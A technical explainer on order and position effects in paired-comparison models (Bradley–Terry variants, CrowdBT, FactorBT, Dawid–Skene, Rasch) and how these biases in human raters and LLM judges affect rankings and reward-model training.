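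Someone who compares two products must try one first. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a text from the research company Ipsos, cites a 1969 study by Day for order effects in paired product tests. Statisticians had begun to allow for order effects earlier. Bradley lists an analysis of variance that Scheffé published in 1952 and an extension of Thurstone's model by Harris in 1957.

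Beaver and Gokhale brought order effects into the Bradley–Terry model in 1975. Write w(a) for the worth of item a, whose logarithm is the score r(a). When a comes first, they add an amount δ to its worth and take the same amount from its rival's:

P(a beats b) = (w(a) + δ) / (w(a) + w(b)).

If δ is larger than the smaller of the two worths, some probability falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Bradley called the need for such a limit awkward. Davidson and Beaver avoided it in 1977 by multiplying instead of adding. In the notation of Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the item presented first has its worth multiplied by γ:

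P(a beats b) = γw(a) / (γw(a) + w(b)).

Taking logarithms gives σ(r(a) − r(b) + κ), with κ = log γ. If γ is 2, for example, the first of two equally good items wins two times out of three, and κ is 0.69. A negative κ means the second item has the advantage.

### Estimating κ

Butler and Whelan explain that the best-fitting scores and γ in the Davidson–Beaver model make each item's expected number of wins equal its observed number, and do the same for the total number of wins by items shown first. For a single pair seen equally often in both orders, this gives the same κ as halving the difference in log-odds. In the earlier example, where a won 70% of the time when first and 50% when second, κ is 0.42.

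With 100 comparisons in each order, the standard error of that κ is about 0.15. Bradley describes a likelihood-ratio test for an order effect, which compares the fit with and without κ. Here the statistic is 8.4, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Free software, including the package documented in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), does these calculations.

Often a rater judges many different pairs just once in each order. For a pair with gap g, the first position wins both times with probability σ(κ + g)σ(κ − g), and the second position wins both times with probability σ(−κ − g)σ(−κ + g). Dividing one by the other leaves e²ᵏ, with k standing for κ, whatever the gap. If F pairs go to the first position twice and S pairs go to the second position twice, the estimate is therefore

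κ̂ = ½ log(F/S).

With F = 200 and S = 50, κ̂ is 0.69. The calculation excludes pairs where the same answer wins in both orders. Inconsistency is a poor measure of position bias because someone who chooses by tossing a coin picks the same position twice in half of all pairs, yet has a κ of zero.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which combines LLM judges with human comparisons, gives an exact condition for identifying κ, with or without reversed pairs. Comparisons must connect all the answers, and at least one closed loop of compared answers must have a nonzero total, where each step from an answer shown first to one shown second counts as plus 1 and each step the other way counts as minus 1. Any three answers compared with one another meet the condition, since three steps of plus or minus 1 cannot add up to zero. Always showing one model's answers first fails it, because the steps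 in every loop then alternate between plus 1 and minus 1 and add up to zero.

Preference datasets that use each answer only once have no loops. If the order was random, the first position's share of wins still shows the direction of the bias but understates its size. With κ = 1, the first position wins 73% of comparisons between equally good answers but only 61% when the quality gap is 2, because a clearly better answer often wins from either position.

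### What randomizing the order does

Suppose answer a is better than b by g, and a coin toss decides which comes first. Averaged over the two orders, a wins with probability

m(g) = ½[σ(g + κ) + σ(g − κ)].

When g is zero, the two terms add up to one, so m is one half. As g grows, m grows too, so the better answer keeps its majority however strong the position effect is. The coin toss makes the systematic bias behave like random noise, but the majority is smaller than it would be without a position effect. With a gap of 1 and κ = 1, the better answer wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, for an average of 69%, compared with 73% without a position effect.

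Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculate how much smaller the apparent gap becomes when the answers are nearly equal. They define D as the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second:

D = σ(κ) − σ(−κ) = 2σ(κ) − 1 = tanh(κ/2).

The log-odds of m change with g at the rate m′(g) / [m(g)(1 − m(g))]. At g = 0 the denominator is ¼, and the numerator is σ(κ)(1 − σ(κ)), so the rate is 4σ(κ)(1 − σ(κ)). Substituting σ(κ) = (1 + D)/2 gives

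4 · (1 + D)/2 · (1 − D)/2 = 1 − D².

Without a position effect, the rate would be 1, so the effect makes a small gap appear to be 1 − D² times its true size. The last column of the table gives the better answer's average share when the gap is 1.

| First answer's share between equals | D | Factor 1 − D² | Better answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.96 | 72% |
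| 73% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 51% |

For small κ the factor is about 1 − κ²/4, so weak position effects do little harm. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives the same flattened curve, because the average m is the same. Bradley remarked in 1982 that neither model of order effects suggests that balancing the orders is "exactly right".

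The flattening is also uneven. If three answers are each better than the next by 1, and κ = 1, then after averaging the two neighboring gaps look like 0.80 each, while the gap between the best and the worst looks like 1.67 rather than their sum, 1.60. As Cai and colleagues point out, this means no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three gaps exactly. The mismatch is minor at κ = 1 but larger at κ = 3, where the neighboring gaps look like 0.20 each and the gap between the best and the worst looks like 0.54 rather than 0.40.

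Ignoring the order also wastes information, as Schaafsma showed in *Paired Comparisons with Order-Effects*. In his hypothetical example, each lady tastes two brands of brandy in an order set by coin toss, and analysts usually record only which brand she preferred. The loss can be large. If D is 0.8 and the items are nearly equal, an analyst who ignores the order needs about 2.8 times as many single comparisons as one who knows κ and includes it in the model.

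### When a reward model needs κ

A reward model scores each answer separately, without information about its position. If the answers were shown in random order and κ was similar throughout the data, the model can still learn which answers are better, but its scores will be too close together. Using a lower τ in fine-tuning can compensate for most of this. For example, with κ = 1, the model learns a true gap of 0.5 as 0.40. At τ = 0.1, fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 52 instead of 148. Lowering τ to 0.079 restores the factor of 148.

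Randomizing is no longer enough when the order depends on the answers, either because the interface was carelessly designed or because a learning algorithm chose the order. If longer answers tend to come first and raters favor the first position, the reward model learns to reward length. Liu and colleagues calculate that leaving out κ reduces the fitted response to quality from 1 to 0.53 when the better answer comes first 40% of the time and κ is 1.

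When a model ignores systematic errors, more data make its wrong estimates look more certain. In simulations for OSCAR, the judges had position and length biases and favored their own model families, and the display order depended on verbosity. When the fitted model left out all three biases, its 95% confidence intervals for the chance that one candidate beats another contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000. When the model included the biases, coverage stayed between 94% and 95%.

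Randomizing the order is also not enough when κ differs between parts of the data. If strongly position-biased judges label the medical questions and unbiased ones label the coding questions, quality gaps between medical answers will look smaller, even though the order was random in both sets. The same problem arises when comparing judges, because position bias can look like an inability to tell good answers from bad.

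Modeling κ takes only one extra coefficient per judge or group of raters. During training, the developer adds κ to the log-odds that the answer shown first is preferred, then drops it when using the reward model to score answers. This requires a dataset that records the display order, which is missing from files that list only a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt.

Some models take both answers as input together and predict which is better, so the order of the answers is part of their input. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and added copies of the data with the two answers swapped and the labels changed to match. This keeps the model from learning that one position wins more often. It doesn't undo the effect of position on the people who made the original choices, and it has no effect on a model that scores each answer separately.

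### Position effects in people

In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Asking raters whether order affects them is therefore unlikely to reveal the effect. Because the stockings were identical, the experiment shows that position can break a tie, but not how often it outweighs a real difference.

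HelpSteer2-Preference offers evidence from the kind of comparison used to train language models. Three to five human annotators compared the two responses in most tasks, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments. Response 2 won in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points between them, favoring Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

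Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have given more weight to the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators also scored each response for helpfulness, and the difference was similar, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Either explanation could account for this, because the annotators saw both responses when they scored them. Showing some of the pairs in reverse order would separate the two explanations.

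Response 2 won 53% of the tasks that had a winner. Even if position caused all of this advantage, it would have little effect on a reward model trained on randomly ordered pairs. If the responses were equally good, κ would be about −0.13 and the flattening less than 0.5%. If the typical gap between them was 2, κ would be about −0.3 and the flattening about 2%. These figures describe averaged judgments, and individual annotators may have had stronger position biases that partly canceled out.

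*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared order bias in people and LLM judges, using 75 crowdworkers and 750 pairs of answers. On average, people chose the same position in both orders for 20% of pairs, counting only the position, first or second, for which this happened more often. The rate was 32% for Vicuna, an early open model. The researchers concluded that people were less biased than LLM judges on average.

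The human result doesn't establish any position bias, though. A rater choosing at random would pick the first position twice in about 25% of pairs, and an unbiased rater comparing answers with a gap of 1 would do so in 20%. Estimating κ also requires the rate of picking the second position twice, which the paper reports for the models but not for people.

### Position effects in LLM judges

Early LLM judges often had strong position effects, but in different directions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of its judges favored the first answer. In Koo and colleagues' tests, Alpaca, a small open model, chose the second answer in both orders for 82% of pairs and never chose the first in both. ChatGPT chose the first answer in both orders for 38% of pairs and the second for 3%, a κ of about 1.3, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes ChatGPT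 as favoring the second position. A κ measured with one prompt and one set of answers may therefore not apply to others.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. It measured whether a judge gave the same verdict when asked again, whether it chose the same answer after the two answers swapped positions, and whether it favoured one position. Chance could not explain the position bias, which varied considerably between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the texts.

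A constant κ would produce that last pattern. With κ = 1, a judge picks the same position in both orders for 61% of pairs when the answers are equally good, but for only 13% when the gap is 3. A judge with the same bias can therefore look much more consistent on an easy benchmark than on a hard one.

Position effects are still large in more recent tests, although the judges named in those tests are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position twice in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. A judge that chose at random, with no position preference, would do so in 50% of pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.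 GPT-4.1-mini favored it on 17, which is too close to half to show an overall preference.

Repeating the same prompt does not expose position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992, and was also among the most position-biased. Its verdicts were stable because it kept choosing the same position.

### Mistaking position bias for poor judgment

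Some methods estimate a rationality parameter β for each judge, which measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and give less weight to judges with a low β. A position effect makes a judge's choices depend less on quality, so the estimate of β can be too low. OSCAR corrects for this by estimating each judge's β and position effect κ together, along with its preferences for longer answers and for models from its own family.

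Liu and colleagues tested the predicted flattening on 18 LLM judges. They estimated position effects and candidate scores from 594 questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 other questions, with and without κ. For the 15 judges that allowed the comparison, the ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included κ. Averaging over both orders still left this judge's sensitivity at 54% of the corrected value, compared with a median of 93% for the 15 judges.

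The formula follows from the model, so its success mainly shows that a single κ per judge describes these judges well. Not every position-biased judge has good judgment once the bias is corrected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Its sensitivity was zero even after the correction, so it was not among the 15.

Across four datasets with 65,208 LLM judgments, including κ lowered the log loss in predicting new judgments by 14% to 23%. Much of that gain is expected, because knowing the order helps predict the judgments of a judge whose choices depend on it. The benefit for predicting human votes was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, scores from the model with κ predicted human votes with a log loss of 0.560, compared with 0.569 without it. The correction also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which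 removed the only difference between the model's ranking of the six candidates and the ranking from human votes.

### Correcting the judges before matching them to people

Even a judge without a position effect may prefer different answers than people do. DIAL treats position effects and this difference in preferences as separate problems. Cai and colleagues first estimate κ and a set of scores for each LLM judge. They then split the scores into a shared ranking and a few directions in which the judges disagree. Finally, they use a small number of human comparisons to find the combination of these that best matches human preferences.

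This reduces how many numbers must be estimated from human comparisons. Scoring 30 items from those comparisons alone requires estimating 29 independent numbers, whereas combining three directions, for example, requires estimating three. Cai and colleagues show that in large samples the expected error is proportional to this count divided by the number of human comparisons, so here DIAL would need about a tenth as many human comparisons for the same accuracy.

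That holds only if some combination of the judges' directions reproduces human preferences. If people value something that no judge responds to, some error remains no matter how many human labels there are. DIAL therefore adjusts the weight on the LLM judgments according to how well the fitted scores predict held-out human comparisons.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, showing the answers in both orders. They report that DIAL handled unbalanced orders and produced rankings close to human ones from few human labels. However, its model of the human comparisons has no position effect term, κ. If people saw the answers in random order, their own position effect only flattens the target slightly, but if the order was unbalanced, DIAL calibrates the corrected judges to a biased target.

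## Models of individual raters

A single position effect κ or length coefficient c describes raters as a group, but one rater may click the left answer out of boredom while another reads both carefully. Statisticians have therefore given each rater separate parameters, at first only for how often the rater is wrong and later for what the rater's errors depend on. These models help when raters err in different ways, but when most raters share a bias, the models can give the biased raters the most weight.

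### Error rates without a known answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often people make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the correct entry. Their model gives each case an unknown true category and each rater a table of probabilities, now called a confusion matrix, for reporting one category when another is true. In a comparison, the categories can be "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Rater k then has two numbers:

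uₖ = P(chooses the first | the first is better), vₖ = P(chooses the second | the second is better).

A careful rater might have uₖ = vₖ = 0.9. A rater who always picks the first answer has uₖ = 1 and vₖ = 0, so the model can represent position bias if the analyst records choices by position.

The EM algorithm estimates these numbers by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each category is to be the true one in each case. The second treats those probabilities as known and re-estimates each rater's error rates. The first step works like a weighted vote. Suppose the two categories are equally common and three raters are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. If the first rater chooses a and the others choose b, the odds in favor of a are 9 × (3/7)² = 1.65, so a has a 62% chance of being better even though two of the three raters chose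 b.

Three or more raters per case are usually enough to determine the error rates, provided that the raters' errors are independent given the true category. However, the model does not assign scores to the items, so it does not distinguish a narrow win from an obvious one, and it cannot use a win for a over b to predict how a would do against c.

### CrowdBT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined rater reliability with Bradley–Terry scores. In their model, CrowdBT, rater k has a reliability ηₖ, the probability of agreeing with the true preference, and

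P(k prefers a to b) = ηₖ σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(r(b) − r(a)).

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes this as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the scores r and one with −r. In effect, each rater's labels are flipped at random at a rate specific to that rater. With ηₖ = 1, the rater follows the ordinary model. With ηₖ = 0.5, the probability is one half whatever the scores are, so the rater's choices have no effect on the ranking. With ηₖ = 0, the rater reverses every preference, so each choice counts as evidence for the item the rater rejected.

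Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. CrowdBT put 69.8% of text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. CrowdBT had little to correct, since it estimated that about half the raters were perfect.

CrowdBT cannot represent a rater who always picks the left answer. If the order is random, that rater picks the better answer half the time, so ηₖ comes out near 0.5 and the model treats the choices as random, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. Ignoring this rater loses nothing, because the choices contain no information about the answers. But CrowdBT does lose information from raters who favor one side and also respond to quality. If such a rater has κ = 2 and one answer is better by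 1, the rater chooses the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, or 61% on average. CrowdBT reproduces the 61% with an ηₖ of 0.74, as if the rater reversed about a quarter of their choices at random.

Another option is to give each rater their own rationality parameter βₖ, which can be negative, so that the choice probability is σ(βₖ(r(a) − r(b))). *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning, replacing the fixed scores with a learned reward for sequences of actions. When one answer is clearly better, a rater with ηₖ = 0.8 still chooses wrongly a fifth of the time, which fits someone who sometimes presses the wrong key. With a positive βₖ, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap between the scores grows, which fits someone who struggles only with close calls. Neither ηₖ nor βₖ can represent a preference for the answer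 on the left.

### Finding the raters with a position bias

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, gave each rater a position effect κₖ. They record a choice as y = 1 if the rater picks the left item and −1 otherwise, and model it as

y = r(a) − r(b) + κₖ + noise,

where a is the item on the left. Their concern was less with robots and careless workers who click one side every time, since a glance at the click counts exposes them. They wanted to find people who compare properly when the difference is plain but click one side when they are tired or unsure.

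The method assumes that κₖ is zero for most raters. One version, the LASSO, minimizes half the squared error plus λ times the sum of |κₖ|. When λ is large, every κₖ is zero. As λ falls, raters enter the model one after another, usually starting with the most clearly biased. To decide where to stop, Xu, Xiong and colleagues build a "knockoff" for each rater, an artificial column of data that has the same correlations as the rater's own column but no real effect on the choices. Any knockoff that enters the model is a false alarm, so the number that enter early indicates how many of the real raters are false alarms too. The resulting cutoff limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of unbiased raters among those flagged.

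In simulations of 150 raters, 50 had a position bias. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and the actual rate was between 10% and 13%. In a crowdsourced dataset about people's ages, it flagged 17 raters. One had clicked left all 63 times, another had clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, and a third had clicked left 32 times and right 48 times. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the third rater's about 9% of the time, so this rater may have been unbiased, although the model also accounts for which items were on each side.

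Xu, Xiong and colleagues finish by fitting the scores again with the flagged raters' position effects included, so those raters' labels still count. Bugakova and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they object that this approach throws away every label from a biased worker. A bigger limitation is the assumption that most raters have no bias at all. It suits a crowd with some careless members, but not one where nearly everyone slightly favors the item on the left.

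### FactorBT

Bugakova and colleagues' own model, FactorBT, covers several irrelevant features at once. Rater k judges by quality in a share wₖ of comparisons and otherwise reacts to the features:

P(k prefers a to b) = wₖ σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − wₖ) σ(fₖ · x).

Each entry of x is 1 if only a has a certain feature, −1 if only b has it, and 0 otherwise. Examples of features are being on the left and having a familiar background design. The vector fₖ contains the rater's reactions to these features.

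FactorBT differs from the additive model σ(r(a) − r(b) + κ) when one item is much better than the other. In the additive model, a large enough gap in quality overcomes any position effect, but in FactorBT, a rater who judges by quality with probability wₖ = 0.8 and otherwise picks the left item will choose a far better item on the right only 80% of the time. Comparisons between very good and very bad items would show which model fits better.

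FactorBT also avoids the exact ambiguity between quality and length, because the two no longer appear in the same sum. To do this, it assumes that raters ignore quality in the comparisons where they react to length. If raters instead add a bonus for length to their judgment of quality, FactorBT can set wₖ to 1 and count the whole bonus as quality.

The first test on real data used a version of the same 624-worker reading task with 13,856 comparisons. Bugakova and colleagues added simulated spammers who always called the left passage harder, up to one spammer for every real worker. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate before they added any spammers, which they took as a sign that some of the real workers had a position bias.

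In the second test, 194 workers compared Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth, so the researchers knew in advance which page was better. Yandex ran both the study and the platform where the workers were recruited. Some workers could recognize Yandex's page by its design and tended to favor it. After the researchers added left-biased spammers, both FactorBT and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model put Google ahead at every level of spam, but only FactorBT's estimate was stable.

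Another dataset compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a spoiled query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half the added spammers always chose the left page and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and CrowdBT both identified the better page, and CrowdBT looked more stable, although it models no biases. Bugakova and colleagues did not explain why. One possible reason is that Yandex's page was better, so the spammers who always chose it were always right and CrowdBT would have rated them as highly reliable. That doesn't explain why the ordinary Bradley–Terry model failed, since the same votes should have helped it too.

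FactorBT needs many choices from each rater. In data simulated from the model, with about 40 choices per rater, its estimates of raters' reactions to two features correlated only 0.50 and 0.47 with the true values. Like the other models, it keeps each rater's parameters fixed, although a rater's state can change during the work.

### Why severity cancels in a comparison

Research on exam grading starts from a different problem, which is that some examiners are harsher than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, gives each examiner a severity. For the grade that rater k gives to answer a on some criterion,

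log[P(grade m) / P(grade m − 1)] = r(a) − d − sₖ − tₘ,

where d is the difficulty of the criterion, sₖ the rater's severity, and tₘ the difficulty of the step from grade m − 1 to grade m.

Now suppose that the same rater grades a and b independently, giving one of them grade m and the other grade m − 1. Write O(a) for the odds exp(r(a) − d − sₖ − tₘ), and O(b) likewise. The probability that a has the higher grade is

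O(a) / (O(a) + O(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The factor exp(−d − sₖ − tₘ) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model. Harsh and lenient raters therefore make each choice with the same probability, so comparison data contain no information about a rater's severity sₖ. This is still true if the thresholds tₘ differ between raters, for example because some avoid the extreme grades.

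A rater's reaction to a feature affects the comparison when the two answers differ in that feature. If rater k adds cₖx(a) to the log-odds for answer a, where x(a) is the answer's length, the comparison with answer b includes the term cₖ(x(a) − x(b)). This is an item-level bias with a separate coefficient for each rater. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning, and their usual example is an examiner who is harsher on one group of students than on another.

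Comparisons can show how cₖ differs between raters but not its general level, and so not the bias that all raters share, because the ambiguity between quality and length still allows the same amount to be added to every rater's cₖ. If one rater's coefficient is 0.4 higher than another's, the two values could be 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and −0.2, or 1.0 and 0.6.

### What rating studies have found

Several 2026 studies have applied the Rasch model to AI evaluation. They all used ratings, where severity matters, and not comparisons.

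*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzes ratings that OpenAI collected for a study of summarization. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on 7-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. Three raters tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. The language model with the highest raw average was T5, which was trained on examples rather than human feedback. After the ratings were adjusted for these differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. The raters who scored one of these models were unusually severe.

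Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and they did not train a model on the adjusted scores. They also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, so the new ranking assumes that the fits share a scale. If each rater had compared summaries instead of grading them, rater severity would not have needed correcting.

LLM judges differ in severity too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve of them grade Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their severities spanned 219 points, but each judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal the differences in severity. Calibrating the judges on essays with known human scores removed these differences but not the judges' disagreements about particular essays, which would carry over into pairwise comparisons.

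Adjusting for raters' severity can still leave large disagreements about quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of 17 small open-weight LLM judges and another to those of eight people. The two models' quality estimates for the same 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.37.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) measured reactions to a feature directly. They had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hate speech and placed the ratings on a scale calibrated with human raters. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person. They then added a term for each combination of an LLM and one of 14 groups that a comment might target. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine LLMs had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it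 targeted Muslims.

If one of these LLMs compared two comments about different groups, its general severity would cancel out, but its reactions to the groups would remain. Sachdeva and Boudol could estimate these reactions because each comment's hatefulness score had already been fixed using human ratings. These estimates therefore measure how the LLMs differ from human raters, and would not include a reaction that both share.

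### When most raters share the bias

Models that estimate a rater's reliability without known answers have to rely on agreement between raters. They treat a rater who often agrees with the others as reliable, which is justified only if correct judgments coincide and errors differ from rater to rater.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when most raters are wrong. They simulated 100 raters who made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items, and varied the raters' average reliability. They started CrowdBT either with every rater treated as fully reliable or with each rater's accuracy on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

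| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, trusting everyone at first | CrowdBT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

In the last two rows, CrowdBT without known answers produced a good ranking, but in reverse order. Its formula stays the same if every score changes sign and every ηₖ becomes 1 − ηₖ, so the true ranking and its reverse fit the choices equally well. Starting with trust in every rater favors whichever of the two rankings the majority supports.

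These simulated raters erred independently, whereas a shared preference for length makes raters err on the same pairs. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs. Seven of ten raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of quality. The other three choose the better answer 80% of the time, regardless of length. A simple version of Dawid and Skene's model estimates one accuracy for each rater. The seven agree with one another most, so the best fit treats the longer answer as correct in nearly every pair. The model then weights each rater's vote by the log-odds of their estimated accuracy.

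| Raters | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who favor length | 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Three who judge quality | 80% | 50% | 0 |

The model gives no weight to the only raters who respond to quality, whereas a plain majority vote would have counted them. This can happen even when the biased raters are a minority, because the fit depends on how consistent the raters are as well as how many there are. Any two of the biased raters agree on 82% of pairs, and any two of the others on 68%. With four biased raters and six who judge quality, taking length as the truth therefore still fits the choices better than taking quality as the truth.

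A few pairs whose correct ranking was known corrected CrowdBT's results in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but they may not be enough here. The known pairs must include cases where the shorter answer is better, since otherwise the seven biased raters will appear highly accurate. Using the pairs only to set the starting values also fails in this example. Even if the fit starts from the true accuracies, any small excess weight on the biased raters grows by about 60% in the first round of re-estimation, and the fit moves back towards favouring longer answers. The known pairs have to constrain the reliabilities throughout the fit, so there must be enough of them to measure each rater's accuracy well.

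An analyst who suspects a length bias could instead record each choice as "longer" or "shorter" and fit the full confusion matrix. The seven raters then choose "longer" 90% of the time whichever answer is better, so the model treats their votes as uninformative and can recover quality from the other three. This works because length has the same effect in every pair in the example. If raters respond more strongly to larger differences in length, their votes will again be correlated. The model also only separates the pairs into two groups, with raters choosing the longer answer more often in the first than in the second. It treats the shorter answer as better in the second group, but the longer one might be better in both, by different amounts.

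### Reliability estimates in fine-tuning

*RE-PO* (2025) fine-tunes language models with a version of DPO that estimates each rater's reliability, using an EM-like procedure to update the estimates during training. It tests the method on MultiPref, a preference dataset that identifies its 227 human raters, and scores the resulting models on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains persisted when a different LLM judged the answers.

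*RE-PO* shows that weighting annotators can improve a fine-tuned model's scores, but not that it removes a shared bias. The method rated most annotators as highly reliable and gave a smaller group less weight. Either a careful majority or one with a shared bias would produce that pattern. The evidence that the model's answers improved comes from LLM judges, which may share the annotators' preferences.

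*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to Dawid and Skene. It estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator over three labels, one for each answer and one for a tie, and uses the estimates to weight preferences in training. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares DPO with and without a filter on annotators and reports small differences. In one comparison, scored by a reward model, filtering raised the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting model from 67% to 68% but lowered the average score of its answers from −6.56 to −6.83.

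Bugakova et al. and Xu, Xiong et al. tested their models of position bias on rankings, not on fine-tuning. Applying such models to preference data requires a record of who made each choice, which many datasets lack. It also helps if several people judge the same pairs. When each pair has only one label, a method can assess raters only by comparing their choices with the predictions of the model it is training. If that model has already learned to favor longer responses, raters who favor them will look reliable.

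## Anchoring and other effects of the rating session

Someone may judge the same pair differently late in a long session, or after seeing another verdict on it, but models of individual raters usually treat a person's reliability and biases as fixed. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies an anchor and measures how people's preference labels change, so the evidence comes from numerical ratings, people checking suggested labels, and simulations.

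### What anchoring is

People anchor when their estimate stays close to a value they encountered beforehand. A buyer who has heard the seller's price for a car, for example, tends to put its value nearer to that price. To measure the effect, researchers show one group a high value and another group a low one, and then calculate

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high value − median estimate after the low value) / (high value − low value).

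Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed this index in 1995. It is 0 if the anchors have no influence and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors.

Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, calculated the index for players of a mobile game who predicted things like flight times and share prices. Players could unlock a hint, which was randomly a high or low figure. The mean index was 0.61. One question about Tesla's share price had hints of $326.00 and $343.55, so an index of 0.61 would put the two groups' median predictions about $10.70 apart. Some of this movement was reasonable, since the hints were true and relevant. But in 12 further questions the hints were invented predictions by a supposed member of the game's team, and these moved the answers even more.

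Anchoring can overlap with other session effects. An order effect depends on which answer comes first, and anchoring on the first answer is one possible cause. Fatigue depends on how long someone has worked, regardless of what they have seen, while anchoring can affect even the first task. Framing changes the wording but not the facts, for example by giving a survival rate of 90% instead of a mortality rate of 10%. To tell these effects apart, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others constant, for instance by showing the same pair early to some raters and late to others.

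### Which anchors cancel in a comparison

Suppose that an anchor A pulls a rater's score for answer a part of the way towards itself, so that the score becomes (1 − w)r(a) + wA. Groups with different anchors then differ by w times the distance between the anchors, which makes w the anchoring index. If the same anchor acts equally on both answers, the difference between their scores is

(1 − w)(r(a) − r(b)).

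The anchor cancels out, as a rater's severity does. The factor 1 − w remains, and it acts like a lower rationality parameter β if the rater's random noise stays the same size. With w = 0.61, a gap of 1 would shrink to 0.39, and the rater would choose the better answer 60% of the time instead of 73%.

The answer read first can anchor the score of the second. If the second score moves towards the first, it becomes (1 − w)r(b) + wr(a), and the gap is again (1 − w)(r(a) − r(b)). So this kind of anchoring makes raters less sensitive to quality without favoring either position. A directional effect needs another mechanism. For example, a rater might accept a claim in the first answer and then mark the second answer down for contradicting it. Averaged over many pairs, this would look like a position effect κ, although its size would depend on how much the two answers disagree.

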